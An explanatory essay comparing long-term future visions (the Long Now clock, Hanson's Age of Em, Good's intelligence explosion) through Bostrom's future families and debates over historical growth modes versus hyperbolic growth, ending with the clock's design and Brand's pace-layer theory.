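# Competing visions of humanity's long-term future: the Long Now, the Age of Em and the intelligence explosion

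## What counts as a vision of the long-term future

A vision of humanity's long-term future describes how the basic conditions of human life will change or stay the same over centuries and millennia, including whether the species survives, how many people there are, how long they live, and whether machines come to think better than people do. For most of history, these visions were theological. Philosophers such as Kant, Hegel and Marx later offered their own, followed by novelists. Since the 1960s, a few engineers, economists and mathematicians have offered visions that they want readers to judge for literal plausibility, as readers would judge a claim about the climate.

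One such picture is a mechanical clock that a team has been building inside a mountain in West Texas to keep time for ten thousand years. The temperature difference between day and night powers it, and around the summer solstice, sunlight falling down a shaft corrects it. The computer engineer Danny Hillis conceived the clock and co-founded the Long Now Foundation, a non-profit that promotes long-term thinking. In *Danny Hillis answers frequently asked questions about the 10,000-year clock* (February 2024), he said he expected it to be fully operational within a few years.

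In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) pictures a few dense, hot cities full of software. He supposes that engineers learn to scan a human brain and run a computer model of it accurate enough to think and behave as that person would. He calls such a brain emulation an em. An employer could train one em and copy it a million times, and Hanson estimates that this world's economy would double in size every month or faster.

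In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1966) imagined a machine better than any person at every intellectual task. Since designing machines is one of those tasks, this machine could design a better one, which could design one better still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion.

These visions probably can't all describe the same future. They are also different kinds of statement, and much argument about the far future goes wrong because people treat them as one kind.

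### Forecasts, conditional scenarios and norms

A forecast claims that something will happen, ideally by some date. A conditional scenario describes what would follow if a stated assumption held, and the person offering it need not believe the assumption. A norm is advice about how to act, which may include acting as if a certain future were coming. Futures researchers draw nearly the same distinctions. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) sorts scenarios by whether their user needs to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a target set in advance. The match is loosest for norms, because a normative scenario in this typology, as Aalto University summarises it, starts from a desired end state and reasons backward, while plenty of ordinary advice about the future names no end state.

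These statements fail in different ways. A forecast can be refuted when its date passes. To refute a conditional scenario, a critic has to show that the consequences do not follow from the assumption, or that the assumption is too unlikely to be worth considering. A norm is harder to refute, but it usually depends on some belief about what is coming, and people who lose that belief may drop the norm.

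The clock is a norm. Hillis calls it a work of imagination meant to get people thinking on a longer scale, and he contrasts it with science fiction because it leaves room for "a future unconstrained by specific predictions". The engineering fits that description, since the mechanism keeps time with nobody there, and only the display and, for the most part, the chimes depend on visitors to wind them. Hillis does believe that people are getting better over the long run by widening the circle of those they care about, but the clock's operation doesn't depend on his being right.

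Hanson's city is a conditional scenario. He assumes that emulations are cheap, then repeatedly applies standard results from physics, economics and other sciences until the details are consistent. Where he has to choose a value, he takes the most likely one or a simple one that makes the analysis tractable, which is why his markets are usually competitive and lightly regulated. A reader can therefore reject em cities without finding a mistake in the reasoning, by doubting that anyone will ever emulate a brain or by expecting governments to restrict copying. Hanson also forecasts that cheap ems will arrive "within perhaps a century". That claim needs separate evidence, because working out details such as em cooling pipes doesn't show that ems will arrive.

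Good's paper contains all three kinds of statement. The conditional is that an explosion would follow if the first machine were built. The forecast is that somebody would more probably than not build that machine within the twentieth century. His opening claim, that human survival depends on building it early, is close to a norm. The forecast failed, but its failure does not affect the conditional. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. No machine of Good's description had appeared by 2023, but a prediction about having the means is harder to score. In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil put the date at 2045. Bostrom (2007), in *The Future of Humanity*, observed that the expected date had been receding by about one year per year. He also pointed out that people who expect a sudden transition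 usually expect it soon, although the two beliefs are logically separate. Because its defenders so regularly give a date, the self-improving machine is best classed as a forecast that rests on a conditional argument.

A norm can conflict with a forecast. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a February 2007 talk in the Long Now's seminar series, Vinge (2007) said he still thought superhuman intelligence was the most likely outcome short of catastrophe. Events beyond it, he said, are "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm", which makes long-term thinking impractical almost by definition. Planning more than fifty years ahead would have great practical importance only if his forecast were wrong. Someone who accepts the forecast therefore has a reason to ignore the Long Now's advice to think long-term, whatever the merits of patience.

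One objection to describing the long-term future is that nobody can predict it or needs to. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, takes this objection from Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, who argued that preparing for the future requires knowledge, a capacity to learn, attention to the present and resilient institutions, but not accurate prediction. He replies that each of these depends on prediction, because lessons from experience are useful only if they will still apply, and calling an institution resilient is a claim about how it will behave later. This seems right, but it shows only that some prediction is unavoidable, not that anyone can predict across centuries. Bostrom concedes that needing a realistic picture of the future does not guarantee having one.

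### Bostrom's four families

Bostrom sorts futures by a single variable, the level of technological development over time. He defines the human condition as the range of that variable within which human life keeps its familiar shape. A civilization can permanently fall below this range (extinction), rise and fall within it (recurrent collapse), level off within it (plateau) or rise above it (posthumanity).

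*Extinction* can mean that a species dies out with no successor, or that it changes so much that its descendants no longer count as members. Bostrom uses the word only for dying out, within a horizon of about a hundred thousand years, and discusses transformation under posthumanity. Extinction could cut short any of the other futures.

*Recurrent collapse* means an endless cycle in which civilization falls and people rebuild it. A single fall followed by lasting recovery does not qualify.

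In a *plateau*, technology levels off permanently, either near today's level or after further growth too limited to transform human life.

Bostrom uses *posthumanity* to mean something broader than the cyborgs the word suggests. A posthuman condition has at least one of these features: a population above a trillion; life expectancy above 500 years; a large share of people with cognitive abilities more than two standard deviations above the current human maximum; near-complete control over what most people's senses take in, most of the time; psychological suffering becoming rare; or any other change as deep as these. He admits that the list is vague and somewhat arbitrary. The definition does not require anyone to alter human biology.

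The futures that people have actually defended fall into the families like this:

| Future | Family | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Long Now | Plateau | A recognisably human civilization persists for ten thousand years |
| Stagnation, with or without population decline | Plateau | Technology stops advancing |
| Repeated collapse | Recurrent collapse | Each recovery ends in another fall |
| The Age of Em | Posthumanity | Vast populations of software minds with indefinite lifespans |
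| Intelligence explosion | Posthumanity, suddenly | Machines far surpass human abilities |
| Ordinary growth | Posthumanity, gradually | Modest growth compounds until it leaves the band |
| AI that spreads slowly | Posthumanity, gradually | The same climb, with AI among its causes |
| Values or rule fixed for ages by one world authority | Plateau | Stable government halts change |

Some of these visions fit their families badly. The Long Now is in the plateau row because Hillis imagines visitors much like us climbing a staircase in the dark thousands of years from now. As a norm, it doesn't commit him to any family. The world authority belongs in that row only if it can halt technological development without using tools, such as mass mind control, that would themselves amount to a posthuman condition. Ordinary growth is the moderate option in the short term, but it never levels off within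 the human band.

Vinge's scenarios for a future without superhuman machines provide an independent test of the scheme. His Wheel of Time, in which disasters and recoveries alternate, is a form of recurrent collapse. His Golden Age is a long, prosperous and mostly peaceful plateau, but he expects the species to become "something greater" eventually, perhaps after 20,000 or 50,000 years, so the family it belongs to depends on how far ahead one looks. His Return to MADness, a large nuclear exchange, could end in extinction or in a collapse, depending on whether the survivors can rebuild. Vinge found the Wheel of Time much more plausible than the Golden Age.

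The vertical axis in Bostrom's scheme measures technology, and he warns that a higher position is not necessarily better. Most of Hanson's ems, for example, are posthuman but live on wages close to subsistence, which for an em is the bare cost of running it.

### Why the far future might be easier to predict

One reason Bostrom suspects that humanity will not stay in the human band permanently is his Technological Completion Conjecture. The conjecture is that, unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. "Possible" means consistent with physical law and the materials available. He compares research to pouring sand into a large box. Where one pours determines which corner fills first, but with enough sand the whole box fills.

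The conjecture would be false if some physically possible technology were too difficult to reach even with endless effort, or if people could develop some technology but never did, while other research continued. Bostrom answers the second worry by arguing that general progress makes neglected routes so easy that a tiny effort suffices. This is persuasive for technologies nobody bothers with, but less so for one that a powerful government works to suppress, because the government would be looking for even tiny efforts. If all research ended, the conjecture would be true but useless, because its condition would no longer hold.

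The conjecture is about capabilities, so even if it is true, it implies nothing about the order in which they arrive or whether anyone uses them.

It does offer a destination, which supports Bostrom's remark that the future need not become less predictable the further ahead we look. It may be hard to guess where a traveller will be an hour into her journey, but nearly certain that she will have arrived after five. Similarly, it might be hopeless to predict which technologies will exist in 2080 but reasonable to predict which will exist in a hundred thousand years, if anyone is still developing them. The comparison holds only if the traveller has a destination and survives the journey. Bostrom also argues that the longer the period considered, the less likely civilization is to stay within the human band throughout, which counts against both plateau and recurrent collapse.

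Hanson and Vinge disagree more sharply about whether we can foresee what lies past the transition. Vinge thinks we can no more imagine it than a flatworm can imagine opera. Hanson replies that past forecasters did foresee, at least dimly, the social effects of disruptive technologies. His choice of ems also helps him, since an em has the habits of the human whose brain it copies. Economics built for people therefore applies partly to ems, but much less to minds of an unfamiliar design.

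### World product and doubling time

Comparing paces requires a common unit. World product is the total value of everything humanity produces in a year, and its doubling time is how long it takes to become twice as large. For steady growth at a rate g a year,

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

At 2 per cent growth (g = 0.02), the formula gives a doubling time of 0.693 / 0.0198, or about 35 years. Bostrom, in a shorter 2009 chapter also called *The Future of Humanity*, put recent world growth at about 3 per cent, which means doubling in roughly 23 years. His longer paper gives approximately 20 years, and *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of Hanson's book, gives 15. These differences are small compared with what follows.

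An economy that doubles every month grows 4,096-fold in a year. At 2 per cent a year, the same increase takes 420 years. Hanson expects the em era to last a year or two, and two years of monthly doublings would multiply output nearly 17 million times.

The same arithmetic is also a problem for slow growth over long periods. Two per cent a year over the clock's ten thousand years is growth by a factor of about 10 to the 86th power. A civilization that lasts that long must spend most of its time growing far more slowly than today's, or hardly at all.

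World product does not measure how well people live. Average income rises only when output grows faster than population. Output has lately done so, growing at 3 per cent by Bostrom's figure while population grew at just over 1 per cent. The population of ems can grow as fast as factories can build computers, so output can grow enormously while wages barely cover a worker's hardware and power.

### Four questions for any vision

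Such different futures can be compared by what drives the change, how fast it happens, who does the work, and what end state it reaches. For Hanson, cheap copying of labour drives the change, the economy doubles within weeks, and ems do nearly all the work. For Good, machines drive the change by improving machines, and they take over even the work of invention. Hillis offers a clock that people maintain and improve for as long as they care to, and specifies no growth rate.

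The end state is the least developed part of these visions. Good described how the intelligence explosion would start and who would be left behind. Hanson set out to describe only the next era, which he estimated would end within a couple of years.

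## What past economic growth suggests about the next era

An economy that doubles every month sounds impossible today, when growth is 3 per cent a year, just as 3 per cent would have sounded impossible to a medieval farmer, whose world took centuries to double its output. Growth has sped up before, and several researchers have asked whether the pattern is regular enough to extrapolate. Hanson sees a few long eras of steady growth with jumps between them, while others see a single curve that has been steepening since prehistory. If either pattern continues, it implies a dramatic change, probably this century, but the historical record behind both is mostly guesswork.

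### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, used 54 estimates of world product, the earliest for two million B.C. Economists have direct estimates only for the last century or two, so the economic historian Brad De Long inferred earlier values from population, using a simple relation between how fast a poor population grows and how much each person consumes. Hanson used De Long's series but replaced its oldest entries with two newer population estimates, ten thousand people in two million B.C. and half a million around 750,000 B.C. Most of the series is therefore derived from population estimates.

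Hanson assumes that each growth mode has its own fixed doubling time. To join one mode to the next he uses a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. If x is the output of the old mode at some date and y the output of the new one, the total is

C = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

The power a sets how sharp the changeover is. When a is 1, C is the sum of the two outputs. When a is very large, C is practically equal to the larger output, so the faster mode takes over almost at once. When a is close to zero, the changeover takes many doublings. Hanson's best fit has a at 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which makes sense because farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour. For industry it is only 0.094. Better farming released workers for industry, and industrial techniques improved farming, so the two modes grew together for a long time.

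The fit gives these values:

| Mode | Doubling time | Date it became dominant | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 B.C. | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 B.C. | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | A.D. 2020 | about 145 times |

Hanson measures the first speed-up against an earlier mode, the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled roughly every 34 million years.

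Hanson assumes that the next speed-up will resemble the earlier ones, which were by factors of roughly 145 to 250 (he writes them as 2^7.2 to 2^7.9). The industrial doubling time is 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks. Dividing that by 145 gives a next doubling time of about 2.3 weeks, and dividing by 250 gives about 1.3 weeks. The comparison with brains gives 2.1 weeks.

Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate", but it looks precise mostly because there are so few cases. One of the three speed-ups isn't economic, and the other two could be similar in size by chance. The estimate also depends on the formula. When Hanson added four exponential curves instead of using the CES form, the fit was almost as good (an average error of 1.8 per cent against 1.7), but the next doubling time could be anywhere from about 18 days to 4 years. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*,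 a mailing-list message from June 1998, Hanson (1998) had estimated between one month and four years.

Hanson's wording also softened, and he should be held to the later, weaker claim. The May 2000 web version says that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within the next century. The December 2000 version, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 2000), says that the record only "weakly" suggests that a new mode might appear, with a doubling time that he now puts in days rather than years.

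The date of the next jump is less certain than its speed. Each past mode multiplied world product by a few hundred before the next one took over. If industry had lasted through as many doublings of world product as hunting or farming did, its successor would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Counting the doublings of each mode's own output while it dominates moves the date to 2067 or 2075. Hanson also tested his curves on data that stopped at 1900. World product grew 37-fold over the twentieth century, and the sum of exponentials predicted 35-fold growth. The CES curve, which he prefers and which yields the two-week figure, predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the start of industry's dominance in 2060.

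The world economy has since grown more slowly than the fit predicted. In the CES formula, the overall growth rate at the moment when two modes are equal is the average of their separate rates. The fit puts that moment in 2020, so world product should by then have been doubling every 12.5 years, or growing by nearly 6 per cent a year. It actually took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019. The industrial mode has not been speeding up as the formula requires, which casts doubt on the 6.3-year doubling time from which the whole extrapolation starts.

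Hanson offers an explanation for why growth might come in jumps. A new mode may need an economy of a certain size, density or level of technology before it can start. It then begins as a small sector that grows at its own fast rate, with no visible effect on the total economy until it makes up a large share. He suggested science as a possible example, because the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product took around a century to double. He later made the em economy, with its copied workers, his candidate for the next such sector.

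### Hyperbolic growth

The rival view treats past growth as a single accelerating curve rather than a series of eras. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, predicted in *Science* that the human population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. They had fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population over two thousand years, as SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) recounts. They argued that people can communicate and form coalitions, so larger populations solve problems faster and grow faster still. Critics called the work ridiculous, but actual population kept up with the curve until about 1993. It then fell behind because of declining birth rates, which are now slightly less than half their 1960 level.

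The equation behind the forecast is short:

g = s × yᴮ

Here g is the growth rate, y is the size of the population or economy, and s is a constant. B measures how strongly the growth rate responds to size. If B is zero, the growth rate stays at s and growth is exponential. If B is above zero, growth is hyperbolic, which means each doubling takes less time than the last.

It also means that y becomes infinite at a definite date. The time needed to grow from y to 2y works out as

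T = (1 − 2⁻ᴮ) / (s × B × yᴮ)

The following doubling starts from 2y instead of y. That makes the bottom of the fraction 2ᴮ times larger, so the doubling takes 2⁻ᴮ times as long. The one after it shrinks by the same factor, and so on. Adding up all the doublings still to come gives

T + T × 2⁻ᴮ + T × 2⁻²ᴮ + … = T / (1 − 2⁻ᴮ)

For any B above zero, 2⁻ᴮ is less than 1 and the sum is finite, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. If B = 0, every doubling takes equally long and the sum grows without limit.

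In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), David Roodman, an economist at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), used data from 10,000 B.C. to 2019 to estimate B for world product at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Two to the power of −0.55 is about 0.68, so each doubling takes about 68 per cent as long as the one before. If the doubling of 2000 to 2019 took 19 years, the next four take 13, 9, 6 and 4 years, and the infinite series ends about 60 years after it began, around 2060. Roodman's own median date for infinite output is earlier, 2047, largely because recent growth, which this calculation starts from, has been slower than his fitted curve.

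Nobody, including Roodman, expects infinite output, but the curve is worth taking somewhat seriously because there is a plausible mechanism behind it. Everyone can use an idea at once, unlike a field or a drill. The economist Michael Kremer built a model on this in 1993. In the model, more people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and in a world living near subsistence, more food means more people. Using population figures going back a million years, Kremer estimated B at 1.22, which would make each doubling take 43 per cent as long as the last.

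*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) gives a simple example of how economic growth can accelerate. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it reinvests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so each stock grows by 4 units instead of 1, from 2 to 6. Output is now 6 × 6 = 36, a ninefold increase, compared with a fourfold increase in the first generation.

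Textbook growth models avoid this acceleration because the standard one, devised by Robert Solow, assumes that technology and the labour force grow at rates set outside the model. If both depend on output instead, the model almost never produces steady growth, and for most plausible parameter values the economy grows explosively. Growth can still accelerate even if new ideas get harder to find, because a larger economy can spend more on looking for them.

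History is less smooth than von Foerster's curve, so Roodman added random shocks to the equation, with mathematics that financial economists use to price options. He hoped the shocks would make an explosion possible but not inevitable. But starting from the 2019 level of world product, the fitted model still makes an explosion almost inevitable, with odds of about 1 in 10⁶⁹ that output never explodes. These odds assume the model is right, and the chance that it is wrong is much larger.

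Roodman's own tests show that the model is at least partly wrong. He fitted it to the data before a given date, ran it forward many times, and checked where the real figure fell among the results. World product in 1820 was higher than in about 95 per cent of the runs. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the data used for those runs included the early industrial revolution. Growth since 1990 has been slower and steadier than the model predicts. A model with the right structure would not predict too little three times in a row and then too much four times. The nineteenth century looks more like a break with the past than part of one smooth curve.

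### Bad data and the modern slowdown

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel concluded that most of the data on growth before modern times are extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates from 10,000 B.C. to 400 B.C. all derive from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Kremer's series and De Long's, which Hanson used, also draw on the same population atlas, by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. In a passage that Roodman quotes, McEvedy and Jones joke that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Because both series rely on the atlas, their agreement doesn't confirm either one.

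Garfinkel also looked at archaeological datasets that he believed economists had not analysed before. The better-grounded ones were, if anything, weak evidence against hyperbolic growth. He accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but he finds almost no evidence that this continued an older trend, and a single transition fits the data at least as well. He adds that Kremer's model may no longer produce hyperbolic growth when newer data are used for a key parameter, and that it probably overstates how much innovation drove growth before modern times.

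If Garfinkel is right, past growth provides much less support for a forecast. Twelve thousand years of accelerating growth would be some reason to expect further acceleration, but a single industrial revolution, however large, is little reason to expect another.

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether growth rises in exact proportion to size (B = 1). A finite-time explosion needs only B above zero, and Roodman's own estimate, 0.55, is well below 1. Roodman is right, but his reply weakens the title claim of Garfinkel's post more than it weakens Garfinkel's doubts about the data, since nobody can reliably estimate 0.55 from invented figures either. Roodman also conceded that growth might come in episodes, and that these might all be over.

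In a comment on Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the figures for A.D. 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use. An error of a factor of 1.5 in the population of A.D. 1 would remove the apparent acceleration between the ancient and medieval periods, and the real error could easily be larger. But he pointed out that growth clearly accelerated after 1500, where the data are better, and that three steady growth modes fit this period badly. The three-mode model also has more adjustable numbers, so it ought to fit better than a simpler one. Hanson reported the opposite result for his own series, with an average error of 10 per cent for the best hyperbola and 1.7 per cent for the modes. However, that hyperbola reached infinity in 2004 and did not allow for random shocks.

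The strongest evidence against continued acceleration is recent and rests on good data. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, which uses De Long's figures plus one for 2013, finds that the growth rate rose with the size of the world economy over the long run but fell far below that trend in the twentieth century. Over the last half-century of its data, growth slowed. World population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

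The slowdown has a good explanation that is compatible with Kremer's mechanism. In the late nineteenth century, rich societies began to have fewer children as they grew richer, so extra output no longer produced extra people. Open Philanthropy's 2021 report on explosive growth, by Tom Davidson, argues that this broke the feedback loop between output and population. Capital and technology could still grow with output, but these alone did not bring increasing returns, so growth stopped accelerating. On this account, growth was hyperbolic while more output meant more workers, and it would be again if something else supplied the workers. The obvious candidate is machines that can do people's work (a later section covers economists' models of this case). The explanation casts doubt on the 2047 forecast, which extends the old curve as if the loop had never broken.

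Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, thinks the dispute over the shape of the curve matters less than it appears to. In *A note on historical economic growth*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he observes that Hanson's modes lead to much the same outcome as Roodman's curve. If each new mode is over a hundred times faster than the last and runs through a similar number of doublings, the modes get shorter, as doubling times do in hyperbolic growth, and their total length is also finite. Even a slow next mode, doubling every two years for twenty doublings, would be over in forty years. But Karnofsky also admits that there is no very strong reason to expect the modes to follow a pattern, and his argument depends on that assumption.

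Economic growth rates have changed greatly over history. By Hanson's estimate, world product took about 909 years to double in the farming era. It doubled in 19 years between 2000 and 2019, nearly fifty times faster. Growth probably also sped up when farming began. An economy that doubles in weeks therefore can't be dismissed just because nothing like it has happened in the past two centuries. But past growth isn't enough to predict when such an economy would arrive, or to make it likely without separate evidence about what would drive it.

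### Kurzweil and the choice of index

Ray Kurzweil reaches a similar conclusion by looking directly at technology. His law of accelerating returns holds that each generation of tools speeds up the making of the next, so progress keeps accelerating. His main example is computing. Hanson cites Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* as observing that computer hardware had doubled every one to two years for decades. Hanson also lists Kurzweil among those who thought that a desktop computer would match the raw computing ability of a brain in roughly the mid-2020s, and that computers might then replace most human labour.

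Bostrom objects that economic growth is a better index of how fast technology as a whole is advancing. Direct measures of technology depend on what one chooses to count. In Hanson's figures for science, the number of important discoveries doubled every 20 years, the number of journals every 15, and the number of engineers in the United States every 10. World product avoids that choice because it weights each advance by what people will pay for the result. During decades of rapid progress in chips, world product took about two decades to double. Hanson notes that sectors often grow much faster than the economy as a whole, but almost always slow down as its size begins to limit them. Computing would have to be a rare exception that raises the growth rate of the whole economy to match its own.

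The version of De Long's series that AI Impacts used probably understates modern progress, because it leaves out gains from a wider variety of goods, such as antibiotics, which were once unavailable at any price. Correcting for this would make growth over the last two centuries look faster, but it would not shorten the doubling time from 19 years to two.

### The ceiling

Steady growth looks like the cautious assumption next to any of these curves, but over the Long Now clock's ten thousand years it compounds to an absurd total. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, compares a total of this kind with the matter available. He takes growth of 2 per cent a year, a little below the recent rate, and continues it for 8,200 years:

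1.02^8,200 ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰

Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. Travelling further wouldn't help, because even a ship moving at the speed of light would cross only a small part of the galaxy in 8,200 years.

Readers objected that economic value isn't made of atoms, so perhaps people can grow richer forever through better music, medicine or software without using more material. Karnofsky responds in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. No physical law links a dollar of output to a quantity of matter, but the required growth is too large for the objection to hold. A human body contains roughly 7 × 10²⁷ atoms. If every atom in the galaxy became part of a living person, the population would be about 10³² times today's, and average income would still have to be around 10³⁸ times higher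 for the economy to reach its projected size. It is hard to say what could make a person's life that much more valuable to them. Any answer would probably involve minds very unlike ours, and that future would no longer be one of ordinary growth.

Energy sets a tighter limit as long as growth requires more of it. World energy use has grown at 2 to 3 per cent a year over the past century. At 2.3 per cent, or tenfold every hundred years, it would exceed the Sun's entire output in about 1,300 years. Economies can learn to produce more with each unit of energy, so this is not a limit on output in the same strict sense.

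Faster growth would only reach the limit sooner. Growth by a factor of 3 × 10⁷⁰ requires about 234 doublings, which would take nine years at Hanson's doubling time of two weeks.

The ceiling rules out growth continuing forever at roughly today's rate. It still allows centuries of such growth, since a thousand years at 2 per cent multiplies output only about 400 million times, which would not exhaust the available atoms. Karnofsky reports in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* that people often ask why anyone should care now about a limit thousands of years away. For most decisions there is no reason to, but the limit matters when comparing long-term futures because it rules out simply extending the present. Growth must eventually slow to almost nothing. It could fade from its current rate, collapse, or end after a final burst that produces in decades the growth that would take millennia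 at 2 per cent.

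## The Long Now: planning for ten thousand years of civilization

A civilization that lasts another ten thousand years will have to grow very slowly for most of that time. The founders of the Long Now paid little attention to growth rates and worried instead that people had stopped thinking about the future. Danny Hillis, who built some of the world's fastest supercomputers in the 1980s, noticed that nobody around him talked about anything later than the year 2000, so the future they discussed had been shrinking by a year for every year of his life. Alexander Rose, the clock's project manager, recalls in *How to Create an Institution That Lasts 10,000 Years* (2019) that Hillis wanted to build the world's slowest computer, a mechanical clock that would tick once a year, bong once a century and send out a cuckoo once a millennium. Hillis first described the idea in an email to friends, then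 in a 1995 essay for *Wired*, according to the Long Now Foundation's *The 10,000 Year Clock*.

In 1996 some of these friends set up a non-profit devoted to the clock. They were led by Stewart Brand, founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, who in the 1960s had campaigned for a photograph of the entire Earth from space. The musician Brian Eno came up with the name. In *The Clock Of The Long Now*, David Rooney explains that "now" means today plus or minus a day, "nowadays" extends about a decade each way, and the "long now" extends ten thousand years each way. The futurist Peter Schwartz chose that figure because farming began about ten thousand years ago.

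Brand (1998) gave a further reason for the project in an interview titled *The Clock of the Long Now*. He said technology was changing so fast that nobody could tell what the Web would look like in ten years, and that people don't feel responsible for a future they can't foresee. The clock was meant to restore that sense of responsibility by moving at the pace of the seasons. The Long Now Foundation calls Brand's 1999 book of the same title "a kind of founding manifesto".

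### How the clock is meant to survive

A pendulum keeps time from day to day, but any pendulum drifts over the centuries, so the clock corrects itself by the Sun. Sunlight enters through a sapphire window at the summit and heats a chamber of air, which moves a graphite cylinder. This movement winds the clock and signals solar noon. Solar noon can differ from noon on an ordinary clock by about 15 minutes, because the Earth's axis is tilted and its orbit isn't a perfect circle. A specially shaped cam corrects for this difference and for slow changes in the Earth's rotation.

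Visitors to the clock turn a capstan to lift a 10,000-pound weight, which powers the chimes, and a second wheel to move the dials forward from the date of the last visit. The ten bells can ring in 3,628,800 different orders, nearly one for every day in ten thousand years. Hillis says the clock doesn't strictly need visitors, but the Long Now Foundation says sunlight can keep the pendulum going for 500 years without human intervention, only a twentieth of the clock's planned lifetime.

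The builders chose materials suited to slow movement. Metals that touch for centuries can fuse, and different metals can corrode each other, so the bearings are ceramic and need no lubricant. The shaft stays dry and at about 13°C all year. The design rules also require the clock to be maintainable with Bronze Age tools and simple enough that anyone could work out how it runs by looking at it.

The foundation considers people a greater danger to the clock than rust. If people stop caring about an object, they scrap it for parts, and if they care a great deal, it becomes a symbol that somebody eventually destroys. Things survive by being large and worthless, like Stonehenge, or by getting lost. This is one reason for putting the clock inside a remote desert mountain.

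The project has taken longer than its managers expected. In 2018, GeekWire reported that Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, had provided $42 million, and that Rose expected about two more years of work before the first visits. The clock first synchronized itself to the Sun at the summer solstice of 2025. By summer 2026, according to the Long Now Foundation, Bezos had taken it over. His team still has to add its own anniversary displays and finish commissioning before visitors can come, while Hillis and the foundation look for a less remote site for the next clock. The foundation never took on the long-term care of the Texas clock, which Hillis said it could not afford, so for now the clock's survival depends on Bezos and whoever inherits it from him.

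### Pace layers

Brand's 1999 book also offers a theory of why some civilizations last, based on ecologists' studies of how forests absorb shocks. A pine needle changes within a year, the crown of a tree over several years, a stand of trees over a couple of centuries and the whole forest over a thousand years. The fast parts respond to a shock while the slow parts carry on. Brand and Eno drew a diagram that applies this idea to civilization, with six layers that change at different speeds.

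*Fashion*, which includes art, is the fastest layer. People try out many things that nobody needs, and most disappear harmlessly, but a few turn out to be useful. *Commerce* picks up what sells and, when it works well, passes some of the wealth on to slower projects. *Infrastructure* includes roads, sewers and communication systems, and Brand adds education and science. These pay back too slowly for ordinary investors, so governments have to support them. *Governance* covers law and government, along with charities and other groups that serve the public. *Culture*, which includes language and religion, changes over centuries and millennia. *Nature* is the slowest and most powerful layer. Brand attributes the end of the Akkadian empire, after only a hundred years, to a three-hundred-year drought.

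Each layer mostly affects the ones next to it. Brand sums up their roles as "Fast learns, slow remembers." The fast layers innovate because a failed fashion or a bankrupt shop does little damage. The slow layers stabilize because they adopt only the few changes that last and limit what the fast layers can do.

Brand is happy for technology and business to change faster than laws and customs, but his model predicts trouble when one layer forces its pace on others. If commerce sets the pace for nature, people use up forests, fisheries and aquifers faster than these can recover. If governance changes suddenly, it causes a catastrophe like the French or Russian Revolution.

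His most detailed example is the Soviet Union, whose government ignored the limits set by culture and nature while forcing the pace of five-year plans on commerce and art. Brand concludes that it was doomed because it cut itself off from innovation and support. The model is partly right, since the Russian language and the Orthodox Church both outlived the Soviet state. But the first five-year plan began in 1928 and the Soviet Union lasted until 1991. In between, it industrialised, fought off a German invasion and launched the first satellite, which is hard to reconcile with being cut off from innovation. The model also doesn't predict how long a doomed society should last, and Brand applied it eight years after the collapse. Economists have an explanation that doesn't involve layers, which is that planners couldn't tell what was worth producing without market prices.

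The science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling says in *Pace Layers* that the scheme can't be falsified or quantified and is basically "a form of Californian mysticism". He uses it anyway, because the results sound like common sense. This seems fair. Pace layers are a good reminder to ask which parts of society a change will reach, but they are poor evidence that a civilization will last.

The claim that the slow layers have all the power is also doubtful. In *Elements of a Durable Civilization*, Brand (2024) writes that people have put enough carbon dioxide into the air to prevent the next ice age, and perhaps all later ones. Commerce and infrastructure unintentionally did this to the slowest layer in about two centuries.

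### What the project assumes

The Long Now Foundation accepts that its advice makes sense only if certain assumptions hold. It wants the clock to measure out a future as long as civilization's past. This assumes that we are in the middle of civilization's history, an assumption the Foundation calls "an implicit statement of optimism".

Planning for the distant future assumes at least that people will exist and that what we do now will affect them. A stable climate would be worth leaving to our descendants even if every present government had vanished. Some of the Long Now Foundation's plans, such as a library for the deep future or a scientific study that runs for centuries, also need an institution to look after them without a break. The foundation hopes to be one such institution. When it announced its first generational change of leadership in early 2025, it imagined "hundreds more to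 come".

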